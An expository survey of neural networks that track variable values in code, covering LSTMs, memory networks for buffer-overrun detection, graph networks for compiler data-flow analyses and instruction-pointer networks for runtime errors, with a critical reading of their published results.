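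Dehghani and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test that Zaremba and Sutskever had wanted. They trained networks to add on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 400. The LSTM got 8 percent of characters right and the Transformer 7 percent, no better than guessing among ten digits, and neither got a whole sum right. The Universal Transformer got 2 percent of the sums right. Whatever these networks had learned about addition did not extend to much longer numbers. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had solved the same test perfectly after training with a special curriculum, so this limit doesn't apply to all neural networks.

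An LSTM can do better than the LSTM row of the table suggests. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) used the same three kinds of task, also with five-digit numbers and a nesting of two, and also made the networks continue from their own output. Its LSTM had two layers of 1,024 or 2,048 cells, and the reported figures are for the best configuration. The LSTM got 99.8 percent of characters right on addition, 97.4 percent on control and 66.1 percent on full programs. A new recurrent network with several memory slots that attend to one another reached 79.0 percent on full programs. Leaving out teacher forcing in training as well as in testing tended to help.

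The rankings also vary between studies. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* compares the same two types of network on much harder programs, with 9-digit numbers and nesting four levels deep, and finds that the LSTMs consistently do better than the network with memory slots. The same architecture scored 83 percent in one laboratory and 99.8 percent in another, so its size and training account for a good part of the result.

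### How far this contradicts the claim of 2017

Choi and colleagues' statement that LSTMs "cannot keep track of how values are changed" was already wrong when they published it, if it is read as a claim about what LSTMs can represent. The gate equations allow a cell to store, keep and replace a value. Three years earlier, Zaremba and Sutskever had shown that training can find weights that carry a number from an assignment to the output, and in at least some cases add to it correctly. Choi and colleagues cite other work on recurrent networks, including Karpathy's, but not Zaremba and Sutskever's paper.

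The claim holds up better as a description of how well such networks did in practice. Getting 12 percent of short programs right is a poor record, and the errors matter especially for buffer overruns. An estimate off by one percent is good enough to compare 70 with 53, but useless when both numbers are 53. One of Zaremba and Sutskever's programs has the same problem. It stores three values and subtracts one large number from another. The correct result is 10017, but the combined strategy's prediction began with a minus sign.

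None of these papers ran a CNN on the program tasks, so the evidence on CNNs comes from argument rather than experiment. The malloc pair shows that a shallow CNN that pools over the whole text cannot tell some programs apart, however it is trained. This argument depends on the window width and the pooling, and it does not apply to a deeper stack of convolutional layers.

The program tasks also leave out the dummy variables that Choi and colleagues' programs include. In Zaremba and Sutskever's printed examples, a later expression always mentions each variable that the program sets, though the LSTM sometimes had to ignore a variable that appeared only in the branch of an if-expression that the program didn't take. The sample programs in *Relational recurrent neural networks* are easier still in this respect. They contain only one variable, x, so a network can do well on them without working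 out which of several stored numbers belongs to a given name. Working that out is a large part of the buffer-overrun task.

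## Looking values up with attention over stored lines

An LSTM has to store values before it reaches the line that shows which matter. To address this, Choi and colleagues proposed a memory network, which stores each input line separately and searches the lines only after it receives a question.

### From stories to programs

Weston, Chopra and Bordes introduced the design in *Memory Networks* (2014) to answer questions about short stories. They thought the memory of recurrent networks was too small, and not divided clearly enough into compartments, to recall facts accurately. In one story, Joe picks up milk in the kitchen, takes it to the office, leaves it there and goes to the bathroom. To find out where the milk is now, the network scores every stored sentence against the question and retrieves the one in which Joe leaves the milk. It then scores all the sentences again, against the question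 and the retrieved sentence together, retrieves the one in which he travels to the office, and answers "office".

Finding the value of y after "x = 3" and "y = x + 4" takes the same two steps, because the line for y refers to x. Joe's location in the stories also works like a variable, since every sentence in which he moves gives it a new value. But the basic memory network puts each sentence into the next empty slot and never overwrites anything, so it ends up storing that Joe went to the kitchen, to the office and to the bathroom. Weston and colleagues noted that the age of a memory doesn't matter for fixed facts, such as the capital of France, but does for stories. They therefore added features that indicate which of two sentences is older.

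Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, turned such stories into the bAbI benchmark, which has 20 kinds of question. A simulation similar to a text adventure game moves people and objects around and produces both the story and the correct answers. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and each task typically has four people, six places and three objects. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes the small vocabulary as suitable for systematic tests but potentially limiting for generalisation.

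The first memory network picked the single best-matching sentence at each step. Training could not adjust this all-or-nothing choice using only the error in the final answer, so the training data had to mark the sentences that each answer depended on. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the sentences. The average changes smoothly with the weights, so the network can learn which sentences to weight most from questions and answers alone. They called each round of attention a hop.

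Their error rates show why the number of hops matters. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after training on 10,000 questions of each kind, for questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of the story:

| Network | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| Memory network, one hop | 0.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| Memory network, two hops | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
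| Memory network, three hops | 0.0 | 2.3 | 14.0 |

The LSTM correctly answered every question that depended on one sentence, but only about one in five of those that depended on two. The memory network with one hop had a similar weakness. Its error on two-sentence questions was 62.0 percent whether it was trained on 1,000 or 10,000 questions of each kind. Adding a second hop nearly eliminated this error.

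Choi and colleagues treated a program as such a story. In the overrun example, with an index of 70 and an array of 53 cells, the lines before the write are the story, the write `buf[i] = 'H'` is the question, and the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". The analogy works well for finding the relevant lines. It works less well for the next step, comparing the index with the array size, because none of the 20 kinds of bAbI question requires a network to judge which of two numbers is larger.

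### The generated programs

Each of Choi and colleagues' programs declares some variables, gives them values or reserves memory for them, and ends with a single array access. The generator assigned variable names such as entity_3 and entity_9 at random in every program, so the same name could belong to an index in one program and to an array in the next. A network therefore has to infer what each name stands for from the program itself.

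All the networks trained on the same 10,000 programs, which contained only 196 different tokens. Every whole number was a token of its own. Four test sets of 1,000 programs each then added complications step by step:

- Level 1 contains only writes to one numbered cell of an array.
- Level 2 adds the C functions strcpy and memcpy, which copy one array into another. These overrun the destination if it is too short for what they copy.
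- Level 3 adds arrays whose length sits in a variable.
- Level 4 adds length variables that receive a second value.

### The network step by step

The stored lines form the memory, and the last line, with the array access, is the query. Every token has two embeddings of 32 numbers each. The network uses one set, E_addr, to determine how well a line matches the query, and the other, E_val, for the content it takes from the line. If w_ij stands for token j of line i, one hop consists of these steps:

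```
a_i = Σ_j l_j * E_addr[w_ij]             address of line i
v_i = Σ_j l_j * E_val[w_ij]              content of line i
p_i = exp(u · a_i) / Σ_m exp(u · a_m)    attention to line i
o   = Σ_i p_i v_i                        response
u  ← u + o                               new query
```

The first two steps add up the embeddings of a line's tokens, so every line becomes one address and one content vector of 32 numbers, however long it is. A plain sum would lose the order of the tokens. It would make `strcpy(a, b);`, which copies b into a, identical to `strcpy(b, a);`. The weights l_j prevent this. Choi and colleagues took them from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who called the method position encoding. For token j of J, and number k of d = 32, the weight is:

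```
l_jk = (1 − j/J) − (k/d)(1 − 2j/J)
```

In the first of the 32 numbers, the weights decrease from early tokens to late ones. In the last number, the formula simplifies to j/J, so the weights increase, and in the sixteenth every token has a weight of one half. For example, `strcpy(a, b);` has seven tokens if the brackets, the comma and the semicolon are counted. The name `a` has a weight of about 0.57 in the first number and 0.43 in the last, while `b` has 0.30 and 0.71. Swapping the two names changes the sum, so the network can distinguish the source from the destination.

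The query u starts as the address vector of the last line. The third step multiplies it with the address of each stored line to get a score, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax exaggerates differences, so scores of 5, 2 and 0 become weights of about 95, 5 and 1 percent. The fourth step averages the contents of the lines with these weights. The fifth adds this average to the query, and the next hop starts with the sum.

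In the example with `buf[i] = 'H'`, the query starts with the names buf and i. One hop may retrieve the line that declares buf, which adds the 53 to the query, and another may retrieve the line that sets i, which adds the 70. If the array's length were stored in a variable n, the hop that retrieves the declaration would add the name n instead of a number, and a later hop could search for n. Choi and colleagues used three hops and a memory of 30 lines, slightly fewer than the longest programs have. A last layer converts the final query into a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), which they rounded. The network learned both sets of embeddings from these labels alone, with no indication of which lines to retrieve.

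This design can handle the pair of malloc programs with swapped lengths that a shallow CNN cannot tell apart. The name `a` and its number are on the same line, so they share a memory slot, and looking up `a` retrieves the right number.

The number of hops sets a different limit. If a length passed through four variables before reaching malloc, finding it would normally take five look-ups in a row, one for the malloc line and one for each variable. The generated programs never require this, because they assign whole numbers directly to their length variables.

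### The scores

Choi and colleagues compared the memory network with Kim's CNN and a two-layer LSTM. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Memory network | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3, when programs begin to store the array's length in a variable. The LSTM loses 13 points there and the CNN 12, while the memory network loses 3. From level 3 on, a network may have to use one line to determine which other line it needs. Similarly, the LSTM failed on bAbI as soon as an answer depended on two sentences.

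All three networks did better on level 2 than on level 1, although Choi and colleagues write that all of them get worse as the level rises.

On level 1 the LSTM came close to the memory network, and both had an F1 score of 0.84. This score combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of faults that the network finds. Choi and colleagues attribute the LSTM's result to a shortcut. In the simplest programs, the array's length always comes before the index, and these are the only two numbers in the text, so an LSTM can compare the first number with the second without connecting either to a name. At higher levels more numbers appear, and the shortcut stops working.

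That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The programs also contain dummy variables, so the shortcut works only for level 1 programs in which the dummies add no numbers. Choi and colleagues don't report how many programs are like this, or whether the LSTM did worse on the others. Even with the shortcut, the LSTM has to keep the first number until the end of the program and compare it with the second. This is a simple form of the skill that, according to the paper's introduction, the LSTM lacks.

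The memory network's accuracy of 0.84 should also be compared with a baseline. If the numbers are drawn evenly, the rule that uses only the index is right about 75% of the time. The memory network would then be about nine points above that rule, and the CNN would be below it.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the memory network made the difference. The memory network stores lines separately, uses attention, and makes several hops, while the LSTM and the CNN do none of these. Testing an LSTM with attention over its earlier states, or a memory network with a single hop, would have helped to separate their effects, but Choi and colleagues tested neither. The bAbI results suggest that the hops were important. The memory network also trained faster, taking 0.63 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 7.13 for the LSTM and 13.21 for the CNN, because it reduces each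 line to a sum before doing anything else.

### One printed trace

Choi and colleagues print the attention weights for one level 4 program, which the network correctly predicted was "safe" with 99.99 percent confidence. The query, with names shortened here, is `memcpy(dst, src, 6*sizeof(char));`, which copies six characters from the array `src` into the array `dst`.

| Stored line | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
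|---|---|---|---|
| `int n = 31;` | 0 | 0 | about 10⁻²² |
| `n = 48;` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `char src[6] = "";` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `char* dst;` | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| `dst = (char*)malloc(n*sizeof(char));` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| five other lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first hop goes to the line that reserves memory for dst, which adds the name n to the query. The second goes to the declaration of src, the other array that the query names. The third goes to the line that sets n to 48. The query now contains what the network needs in order to compare 48 with 6. (The paper's accompanying text describes a different program, with a strcpy and lengths of 69 and 99, but the hops follow the same order.)

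A stored line can influence this network's output only through its attention weight, so the verdict for this program depended on the query and three stored lines, and the 31 had practically no effect. We couldn't conclude this from the weights of a single layer in a Transformer, because each layer mixes information from different tokens.

Choi and colleagues presented the trace to "prove that our model solves the tasks in our desired manner". It cannot prove that much, partly because the example is a poor one. The query already contains the 6, so the network didn't need the second hop to find the length of src. The verdict also doesn't depend on choosing the right value of n. Six characters fit into either 31 or 48 cells, so a network that used the old value would also have predicted "safe".

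A weight of 1 also doesn't show what the last layer did with the line's content. An easy check would have been to change 48 to 5, which makes the copy unsafe, and run the network again. If the verdict stayed the same, the network would have retrieved the right line without using the number in it. With a copy of 40 characters, which fits into 48 cells but not into 31, the correct verdict would have depended on which of the two values was used. The paper reports no such tests, and it doesn't count how often the attention fell on the right lines across the 4,000 test programs.

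### The missing order of the lines

The formulas in the paper give the network no information about the order of the stored lines, so the third hop in the trace is weaker evidence than it seems that the network found the latest value of n.

Whatever embeddings the network has learned, it gives the same verdict for every ordering of the stored lines. The address and content of a line depend only on its tokens. Its attention weight depends on its address, the query, and the sum in the denominator, which doesn't depend on the order of the lines. Reordering the lines therefore doesn't change any line's weight or content, so the response o, a weighted sum of the contents, stays the same. The next query, every later hop, and the final output are then the same too.

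These two programs consist of the same lines:

```
int n = 31;
char *buf;
n = 48;
buf = malloc(n * sizeof(char));
buf[40] = 'H';
```

```
int n = 31;
char *buf;
buf = malloc(n * sizeof(char));
n = 48;
buf[40] = 'H';
```

In the upper program, buf has 48 cells and the write is safe. In the lower one, n changes only after the call to malloc, so buf has 31 cells and the write is out of bounds. The network as published must classify both programs the same way, so it will always be wrong about one. Choi and colleagues write that level 4 includes both orders.

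The network could still have produced the trace without any information about order. The first value of n appears in a declaration, `int n = 31;`, and the second in a plain assignment, `n = 48;`. The network can learn to give more weight to the line without "int", which is the right line in this trace. But if `n = 48;` came below the malloc line, the network would give it the same weight, even though the right value would then be 31.

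An LSTM can overwrite an old value with the new one, but it may lose values it needs later. The memory network keeps every value, so it has to select between the old and the new.

How much this should have lowered accuracy on level 4 depends on the test programs. Suppose that every program changed its length variable once, before or after malloc with equal probability, and that the generator drew the old length, the new length and the index evenly and independently. The index would fall between the two lengths in one program out of three, and only in those programs would the order affect the verdict. A network without information about the order would get half of them wrong, so it would fail on one program in six even if it made no other errors. Yet the memory network's accuracy fell by only one point from level 3 to level 4. Perhaps few of the programs contain a change that affects the verdict,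 or nearly all the changes come on the same side of malloc. The tested network may also have received some information about order that the formulas omit. In the first two cases, the score of 0.82 would be weak evidence that the network can handle reassignment.

The problem also affects the story Choi and colleagues use to introduce their method. John moves to the bedroom and later goes to the garden, and the question is whether he is in the garden. They say the network uses the sequential structure to identify the later sentence as relevant. By their formulas, however, the network would give the same answer if the two sentences were swapped and John ended up in the bedroom.

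Memory networks in general don't have this limitation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose network Choi and colleagues adapted, added a learned vector T(i) to each stored sentence:

```
m_i = Σ_j l_j * A[w_ij] + T(i)
```

Here A is a table of embeddings, and i counts the sentences backwards from the question, so the last sentence of the story always has the same vector. With this term, two identical sentences in different places have different addresses. Choi and colleagues kept the part of the formula that encodes token order within a line but left out the part that encodes the order of the lines. They don't discuss the omission, but in the published conference version of their paper they suggest networks that "preserve state changes" as future work.

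The network still has to use this information correctly. To determine the length of buf, it needs the last assignment to n before the malloc line, so it has to find that line and then compare its position with those of the assignments.

### A replication with lower scores

Sestili and colleagues trained a memory network ten times on the same 10,000 programs, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. On level 4, the F1 scores ranged from 59.6 to 77.9 percent, with a median of 71.3. Choi and colleagues had reported 82 percent, higher than any of the ten runs.

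Sestili and colleagues changed the network in five ways, so this wasn't an exact replication. They put a token with the line number at the start of every line, because the memory network otherwise "has no way of representing line order". During training, they randomly blanked out part of each line's vector, a common way to discourage memorisation. They added a learned matrix and a normalisation step to each hop. They also lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.01 to 0.001, because only the lower rate gave acceptable results.

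The line numbers supply the information that the original formulas lack, so they should have made level 4 easier. Some of the other changes may have made training on this small dataset harder, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It shows that the result is sensitive to training details, as the LSTM results on program tasks were.

Sestili and colleagues suspected another cause, the way Choi and colleagues had selected their runs. Choi and colleagues averaged the ten runs with the smallest training error but didn't report how many runs they chose these from. If there were many more than ten, the average describes the network at its best rather than a typical run. Such selection isn't unreasonable in itself, since it relies on the error on the training programs, not the test programs, and anyone who wanted one working detector would do something similar. Sukhbaatar and colleagues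 also kept the best of their runs, because some starting weights led to very poor results, but they reported choosing it from ten. Among Choi and colleagues' selected runs, the standard deviation on level 4 was only 2 points, while the replication's runs were up to 18 points apart.

The lower scores also weaken the comparison with the other networks. On level 4, the LSTM had an F1 score of 64 percent and the CNN 62. The memory network led the LSTM by 18 points in the original paper, but the replication's median is only 7 points above the LSTM's original score, and its worst run is below both the LSTM and the CNN. Sestili and colleagues didn't retrain those two networks, whose scores may also come from selected runs. And if half of the level 4 programs are unsafe, a detector that warned about every program would have an F1 score of 67 percent, only slightly below the replication's median.

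The other objection is that none of the programs is valid C. Sestili and colleagues couldn't run static analysers on them without altering them significantly, so they couldn't measure how far the memory network fell short of such tools. They wrote a generator that produces valid C, and on its programs their network reached a median F1 score of 91.7 percent after training on about fifteen times as many examples.

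## Following branches and loops

Choi and colleagues' programs run straight from top to bottom, so every number that matters appears on some line, and a network can find it by retrieving that line. But after a branch, either of two lines may have set a variable last, depending on a condition. After a loop, the variable's value may not appear on any line, because many small updates produced it.

The sample function that Sestili and colleagues print contains an easy write and a harder one. Here it is with shorter names:

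```
char a[11];
int low = 9;
int limit = rand();
int i = 42;
if (limit < low) {
} else {
    limit = 69;
}
while (i < limit) {
    i++;
}
char b[50];
a[i] = 's';
int j = 75;
b[j] = 'S';
```

Checking the write to b takes two look-ups, one for the index j and one for the length of b. Since j is 75 and b has 50 cells, the write is out of bounds. At the write to a, i is 42 or 69, depending on rand, as in the earlier version. Here a has only 11 cells, so both values are out of bounds, and a network that finds only the 42 and the array's length gives the right verdict. In the earlier version, where a had 50 cells, the same network would wrongly accept the write because it would miss the 69.

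A network could also handle this loop without counting. Because i rises in steps of one until it reaches limit, its final value is the larger of 42 and 69, and both numbers are in the text. The network could retrieve the two numbers and the array's length, compare the larger number with the length, and be right about every loop of this form.

### Memory networks against static analysers

Sestili and colleagues named their dataset s-bAbI, after the bAbI stories. Each program is a single function in valid C. It has at least one branch, loop or unknown value from rand, and at most three branches and loops in total. The programs are easier in one respect than Choi and colleagues' harder levels, because array lengths are declared as plain numbers rather than variables.

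Every line has one of six labels. Two are for lines without a buffer write, one for those inside the function's body and one for those outside it. The other four classify each write as safe or unsafe, and as "conditional" or "tautological". Sestili and colleagues call a write conditional if its safety depends on control flow (the order in which lines execute), like the write to a, and tautological if it doesn't, like the write to b.

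They trained the memory network on up to 153,600 files with 307,650 labelled writes, and tested it on another 76,549 writes. They ran four static analysers on the same test programs: Frama-C, the Clang static analyser, Cppcheck and an unnamed commercial tool. The table gives percentages, and the memory network's are medians of ten training runs. The last column covers the reduced test set, which suits tools that treat a program as ending at its first overrun.

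| Tool | Faults found | Warnings that are right | F1 | F1, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 88.2 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| Commercial tool | 86.8 | 100 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| Frama-C | 74.2 | 100 | 85.2 | 98.6 |
| Cppcheck | 68.8 | 96.7 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| Clang | 57.3 | 99.9 | 72.9 | 84.9 |

On the full set, the memory network found more faults than any of the analysers, but about one in twenty of its warnings was false. On the reduced set, Frama-C clearly beat it, finding 97.2 percent of the faults. Sestili and colleagues attribute the rest to flaws in how they had reduced the set. Frama-C's method of following intervals through a program was therefore enough to solve this benchmark almost completely.

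The F1 score also favours tools that warn often. Since 59 percent of the writes are unsafe, a tool that warned about every write would score 74 percent, more than Clang, whose warnings were almost never wrong. The network also had an advantage over the analysers, because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled writes from the generator that produced the test. Sestili and colleagues didn't expect it to work on code from any other source.

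It needed most of that training data. Each doubling of the training set raised the median F1 score by less than the one before:

| Training files | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| 9,600 | 84.8 |
| 19,200 | 88.5 |
| 38,400 | 90.1 |
| 76,800 | 91.3 |
| 153,600 | 91.7 |

With the smallest set, the ten runs ranged from 77.8 to 87.4 percent. More data generally made the results steadier, but one of the ten runs on 76,800 files reached only 79.6 percent, while the others were all above 90.

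Nobody has labelled real code on this scale. The Juliet suite has only about 35 faulty lines for each of its 116 overrun variants, and the network learned only to repeat a single label on it. The static analysers also did badly on Juliet, with F1 scores from 2.2 percent for Cppcheck to 40.6 percent for the commercial tool, but they don't depend on the number of examples.

The network's mistakes give some idea of what it had learned. It almost never confused conditional writes with tautological ones. Sestili and colleagues think it told them apart by which names occur together, since the index of a conditional write always appears in the condition of a branch or loop and the index of a tautological write never does. This cue is syntactic, and the network could still make the distinction when the researchers replaced every number with 0.

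Telling safe writes from unsafe ones was harder. The published counts give the network an accuracy of about 95.8 percent on tautological writes and 85.5 percent on conditional ones. A much simpler rule could have produced the second figure, so it doesn't establish that the network followed branches and loops most of the time. About two thirds of the conditional writes are unsafe, the share expected if the index could end up as either of two random numbers and the larger one determined whether the write counted as safe. If the programs do work this way, a rule could ignore one of the two numbers and warn whenever the other lies outside the array or the array has fewer than 50 cells. This rule would be right 87.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the network.

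A better test would use only the programs in which the two numbers lead to different verdicts. Sestili and colleagues don't report separate results for those programs.

### Data flow as a compiler sees it

A compiler translates source code into machine code and optimizes it for speed. It may delete a line only if no later line uses the result, so it has to track where values go. *Deep Data Flow Analysis* (Cummins, Leather and colleagues, 2020) turns five standard compiler analyses into a benchmark for neural networks, DeepDataFlow. The benchmark contains 461,000 files from sources such as the Linux kernel, the machine-learning library TensorFlow and student exercises. All are expressed as simple instructions in the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework.

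This short program is enough to illustrate the analyses:

```
1  x = read()
2  if x > 0:
3      y = x + 1
   else:
4      y = 0
5  print(y)
```

Line 5 is reachable from line 3, but line 4 is not. Line 2 dominates line 5, meaning that every route to line 5 passes through it. Line 3 doesn't dominate line 5, because execution can go through line 4 instead. The y on line 5 depends on lines 3 and 4 and, through x, on line 1. The variable x is live after line 2, since line 3 may still use it, but not after line 3. The fifth analysis looks for common subexpressions, such as a second "x + 1" elsewhere in the program.

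In each example, one instruction or variable carries a mark, and the network has to decide for all the others whether they belong to the answer. Compilers already solve these problems perfectly, so the labels are exact. Only a small part of a program usually belongs to the answer, so a network that always said no would be right 87 percent of the time. The results are therefore F1 scores, here in percent. The scores for March 2020 come from an earlier paper, Cummins, Fisches and colleagues (2020), in *ProGraML*, which used a similar test with a different LSTM:

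| Analysis | LSTM, March 2020 | LSTM, November 2020 | Graph network, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 50.4 | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| Dominance | 13.8 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Data dependencies | 23.6 | not possible | 99.7 |
| Liveness | not possible | not possible | 93.7 |
| Common subexpressions | 21.4 | 0.0 | 99.6 |

The gap is very large, but the design of the LSTMs gave them little chance of doing well. Both read the instructions from first to last and gave an answer for each one as they went. The instructions that a value depends on usually come before it, so the LSTM had to give its answers for them before it reached the mark showing which value the question was about. The March LSTM often selected only the marked instruction. On data dependencies, 99.9 percent of its selections were right, but it found only 13.6 percent of the instructions it should have selected.

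The November LSTM was also handicapped by its vocabulary, which consisted of whole instructions without their names and numbers and covered only 34 percent of what appeared in the test programs. LLVM code uses names for branch targets and for the results of earlier instructions. Without them, an LSTM can see that the program may jump, but it cannot see where to or which earlier result an instruction uses. These scores therefore reflect that encoding much more than recurrent networks in general. An LSTM that kept the names and read the program in both directions would have been a fairer comparison, but neither paper tested one.

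The graph network doesn't read the program as a sequence. ProGraML, the representation it works on, turns every instruction, variable and constant into a point, and connects the points with three types of edges. Control edges lead from an instruction to those that may execute next, data edges connect values with the instructions that produce or use them, and call edges connect functions. Each point has a state, which the network updates in rounds:

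```
message from w to v = W_type (h_w * g_pos) + b_type
new h_v             = GRU(h_v, average of the messages to v)
```

Here h_w is the state of a neighbouring point w. Each type of edge has its own weights W and b, and g encodes the edge's position so the network can distinguish a / b from b / a. The GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, combines the old state with the new messages. Each edge also has a copy in the opposite direction, so information can travel backwards. After 30 rounds, a last layer converts each state into a yes or a no.

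This graph includes each constant's data type, such as 32-bit integer, but not its value. So the two programs in a minimal pair, one with x = 3 and the other with x = 5, give the network exactly the same input. The network can still learn the route a value takes through the program, but it has no way to determine the value itself.

### How far information has to travel

In each round, information moves along one edge. The scores in the table are for programs that a conventional analysis can solve in 30 steps or fewer. When Cummins and colleagues ran the trained networks for 60 rounds on programs that needed up to 60 steps, the scores barely changed, which suggests that the networks had learned a rule they could keep applying. But when they ran the networks for 200 rounds on all programs, the score for dominance fell from 100 percent to 12.3 percent, and the score for liveness fell from 93.7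 percent to 62.5 percent. In both cases the networks began to select far too much. For the other analyses, 200 rounds were sometimes too few. The longest analysis in the dataset takes 28,727 steps.

A static analyser avoids this problem because it stops when another pass would change nothing. *DFA-Net* (Brauckmann, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that does the same. One small learned function models the effect of an instruction, and another combines information where paths through the program meet. The network applies them in the order that compilers use until the results stop changing. Its memory also grows with the program. It was trained first on simple programs and then on more complex ones. On complex test programs, its F1 score for dominance was 98.9 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for a graph network using ProGraML. For data dependencies, the scores were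 76.1 and 0.9 percent.

In *Bridging the Gaps Between Graph Neural Networks and Data-Flow Analysis*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the more closely their graph networks followed the steps of the conventional algorithm, the better they generalised. The network that matched the algorithm most closely stayed accurate on inputs ten times larger than those in training. It was trained only on inputs and final answers, and did about as well as networks also trained on all the intermediate steps.

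### A soft instruction pointer

None of these compiler analyses determines what number a variable holds. In *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks*, Bieber, Sutton and colleagues (2020) designed a network to both follow a program's path and calculate its result. They modelled it on an interpreter, the software that runs a Python program. An interpreter stores the current values of the variables and an instruction pointer, which marks the line to execute next. At a branch, it evaluates the condition and moves the pointer to one of two lines.

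The network receives the program's control flow graph, which shows for each line which lines may follow it. But a network that moved a pointer to exactly one line would be hard to train, for the same reason as the first memory network, which picked exactly one sentence. Bieber and colleagues therefore spread the pointer over several lines. Each line n has a share p_n of the pointer and its own hidden state h_n, and one step works like this:

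```
a_n    = RNN(h_n, line n)            state after executing line n
b_nm   = softmax(Dense(a_n))         share passed from line n to line m
new p_m = Σ_n p_n b_nm               pointer at line m
new h_m = Σ_n p_n b_nm a_n           state at line m
```

The function Dense is a learned layer with two outputs, one for each side of a branch. If only one line can follow, b_nm is simply 1. Take this program, in which % gives the remainder of a division:

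```
0  v0 = 407
1  if v0 % 10 < 3:
2      v0 += 4
   else:
3      v0 -= 2
4  (end)
```

The remainder is 7, so the condition is false and line 3 should run. A network that is 90 percent confident of this would move the pointer as follows:

| Step | Line 0 | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

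The final state is a weighted average of two states, with weight 0.9 on the one where v0 is 405 and 0.1 on the one where it is 411. An interval analyser would keep both possibilities where the paths meet, as [405, 411]. The network averages them, and a later layer may not be able to recover the less likely one. This does little harm to predictions of a program's output if the branch decisions are nearly certain, as they often were after training. But it could hide an overrun that happens only in the less likely case.

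Bieber and colleagues trained the network on five million generated programs of up to ten lines, with branches and nested loops, and tested it on 4,500 programs of 20 to 100 lines. The task was to predict the last three digits of v0 at the end. The programs have up to ten variables, but all except v0 only count the passes of a loop, so the network rarely has to work out which variable a number belongs to. These are the percentages of correct answers:

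| Network | Correct |
|---|---|
| LSTM that follows the true path | 66.4 |
| Instruction-pointer network | 62.1 |
| The same, with a graph network's way of updating lines | 50.7 |
| LSTM that reads the lines in order | 32.0 |
| Instruction-pointer network without the pointer | 28.1 |
| Standard graph network | 16.0 |

The LSTM that read the lines in order did almost as well as the instruction-pointer network on programs as short as those in training, but it fell further behind as programs got longer.

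The network had only enough steps to go through each loop about twice, so it had to learn shortcuts instead of executing every pass. In one printed example, the loop runs seven times, but the pointer visits its body only once and the network still gets the right answer. At some program lengths, the network did better than the LSTM that followed the true path through every pass.

The network in *Neuro-Symbolic Execution of Generic Source Code* (Hu and Tian, 2023) always takes such a shortcut. It executes each loop body and each side of a branch only once, on the assumption that this is enough to capture the meaning. It also stores a separate vector under each variable's name, so it doesn't have to fit all variables into one state. A single pass may be enough to find a variable used in the wrong place, which is the task Hu and Tian tested, but it can't be enough in general to tell a value of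 42 from one of 69.

### Errors in 2.4 million Python programs

Generated programs with one main variable are very different from real code. In *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs*, Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022) instead used programs that people had written for programming competitions. They ran about three million Python submissions on a sample input and recorded which ones crashed and how. After removing programs that were too long or called user-defined functions, they had 2.44 million, averaging 14 lines. The networks had to predict one of 26 outcomes, such as "no error", a division by zero or an index outside a list. No problem had submissions in both the training set and the test set.

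Since 93.4 percent of the programs ran without an error, Bieber and colleagues reduced the test set until about half of its programs crashed. They also extended the network so that each line can pass part of the pointer to a special error node. At the end, the network predicts an error based on how much of the pointer has reached that node.

Many crashes depend on the input, which the networks didn't see. In some experiments, they received the competition's description of the input instead, for instance that the first line contains a number between 1 and 100. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the description at the top of the program as a comment where there is one:

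| Network | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph network | 62.8 | 68.3 |
| Transformer | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| LSTM | 66.1 | 68.1 |
| Instruction-pointer network | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| The same, with an error node | 68.7 | 71.6 |

When the network could consult the description at every step, accuracy rose to 73.8 percent. The lead over the LSTM is real, since accuracy varied by about half a point or less across repeated runs of the main networks, except for the standard graph network. But it is small compared with the lead on generated programs. The Transformers were small, with at most six layers, so their results are weak evidence about today's language models.

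Most of the errors in this dataset depend less directly on values than buffer overruns do. About a quarter of the crashing test programs fail because Python can't find a name or a module, which can be detected without knowing any values. The errors that depend most directly on values (a bad list index, a missing dictionary key and a division by zero) make up only about 6 percent. A gain of three or four points in overall accuracy could come entirely from the other kinds of error.

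The more surprising result concerns the location of the errors. The networks learned only whether a program crashed and with what kind of error, never on which line. But the error node receives its share of the pointer from particular lines, and adding up these contributions over all steps gives a probability for each line:

```
P(error at line n) = Σ_t p_t,n · b_t,n,error
```

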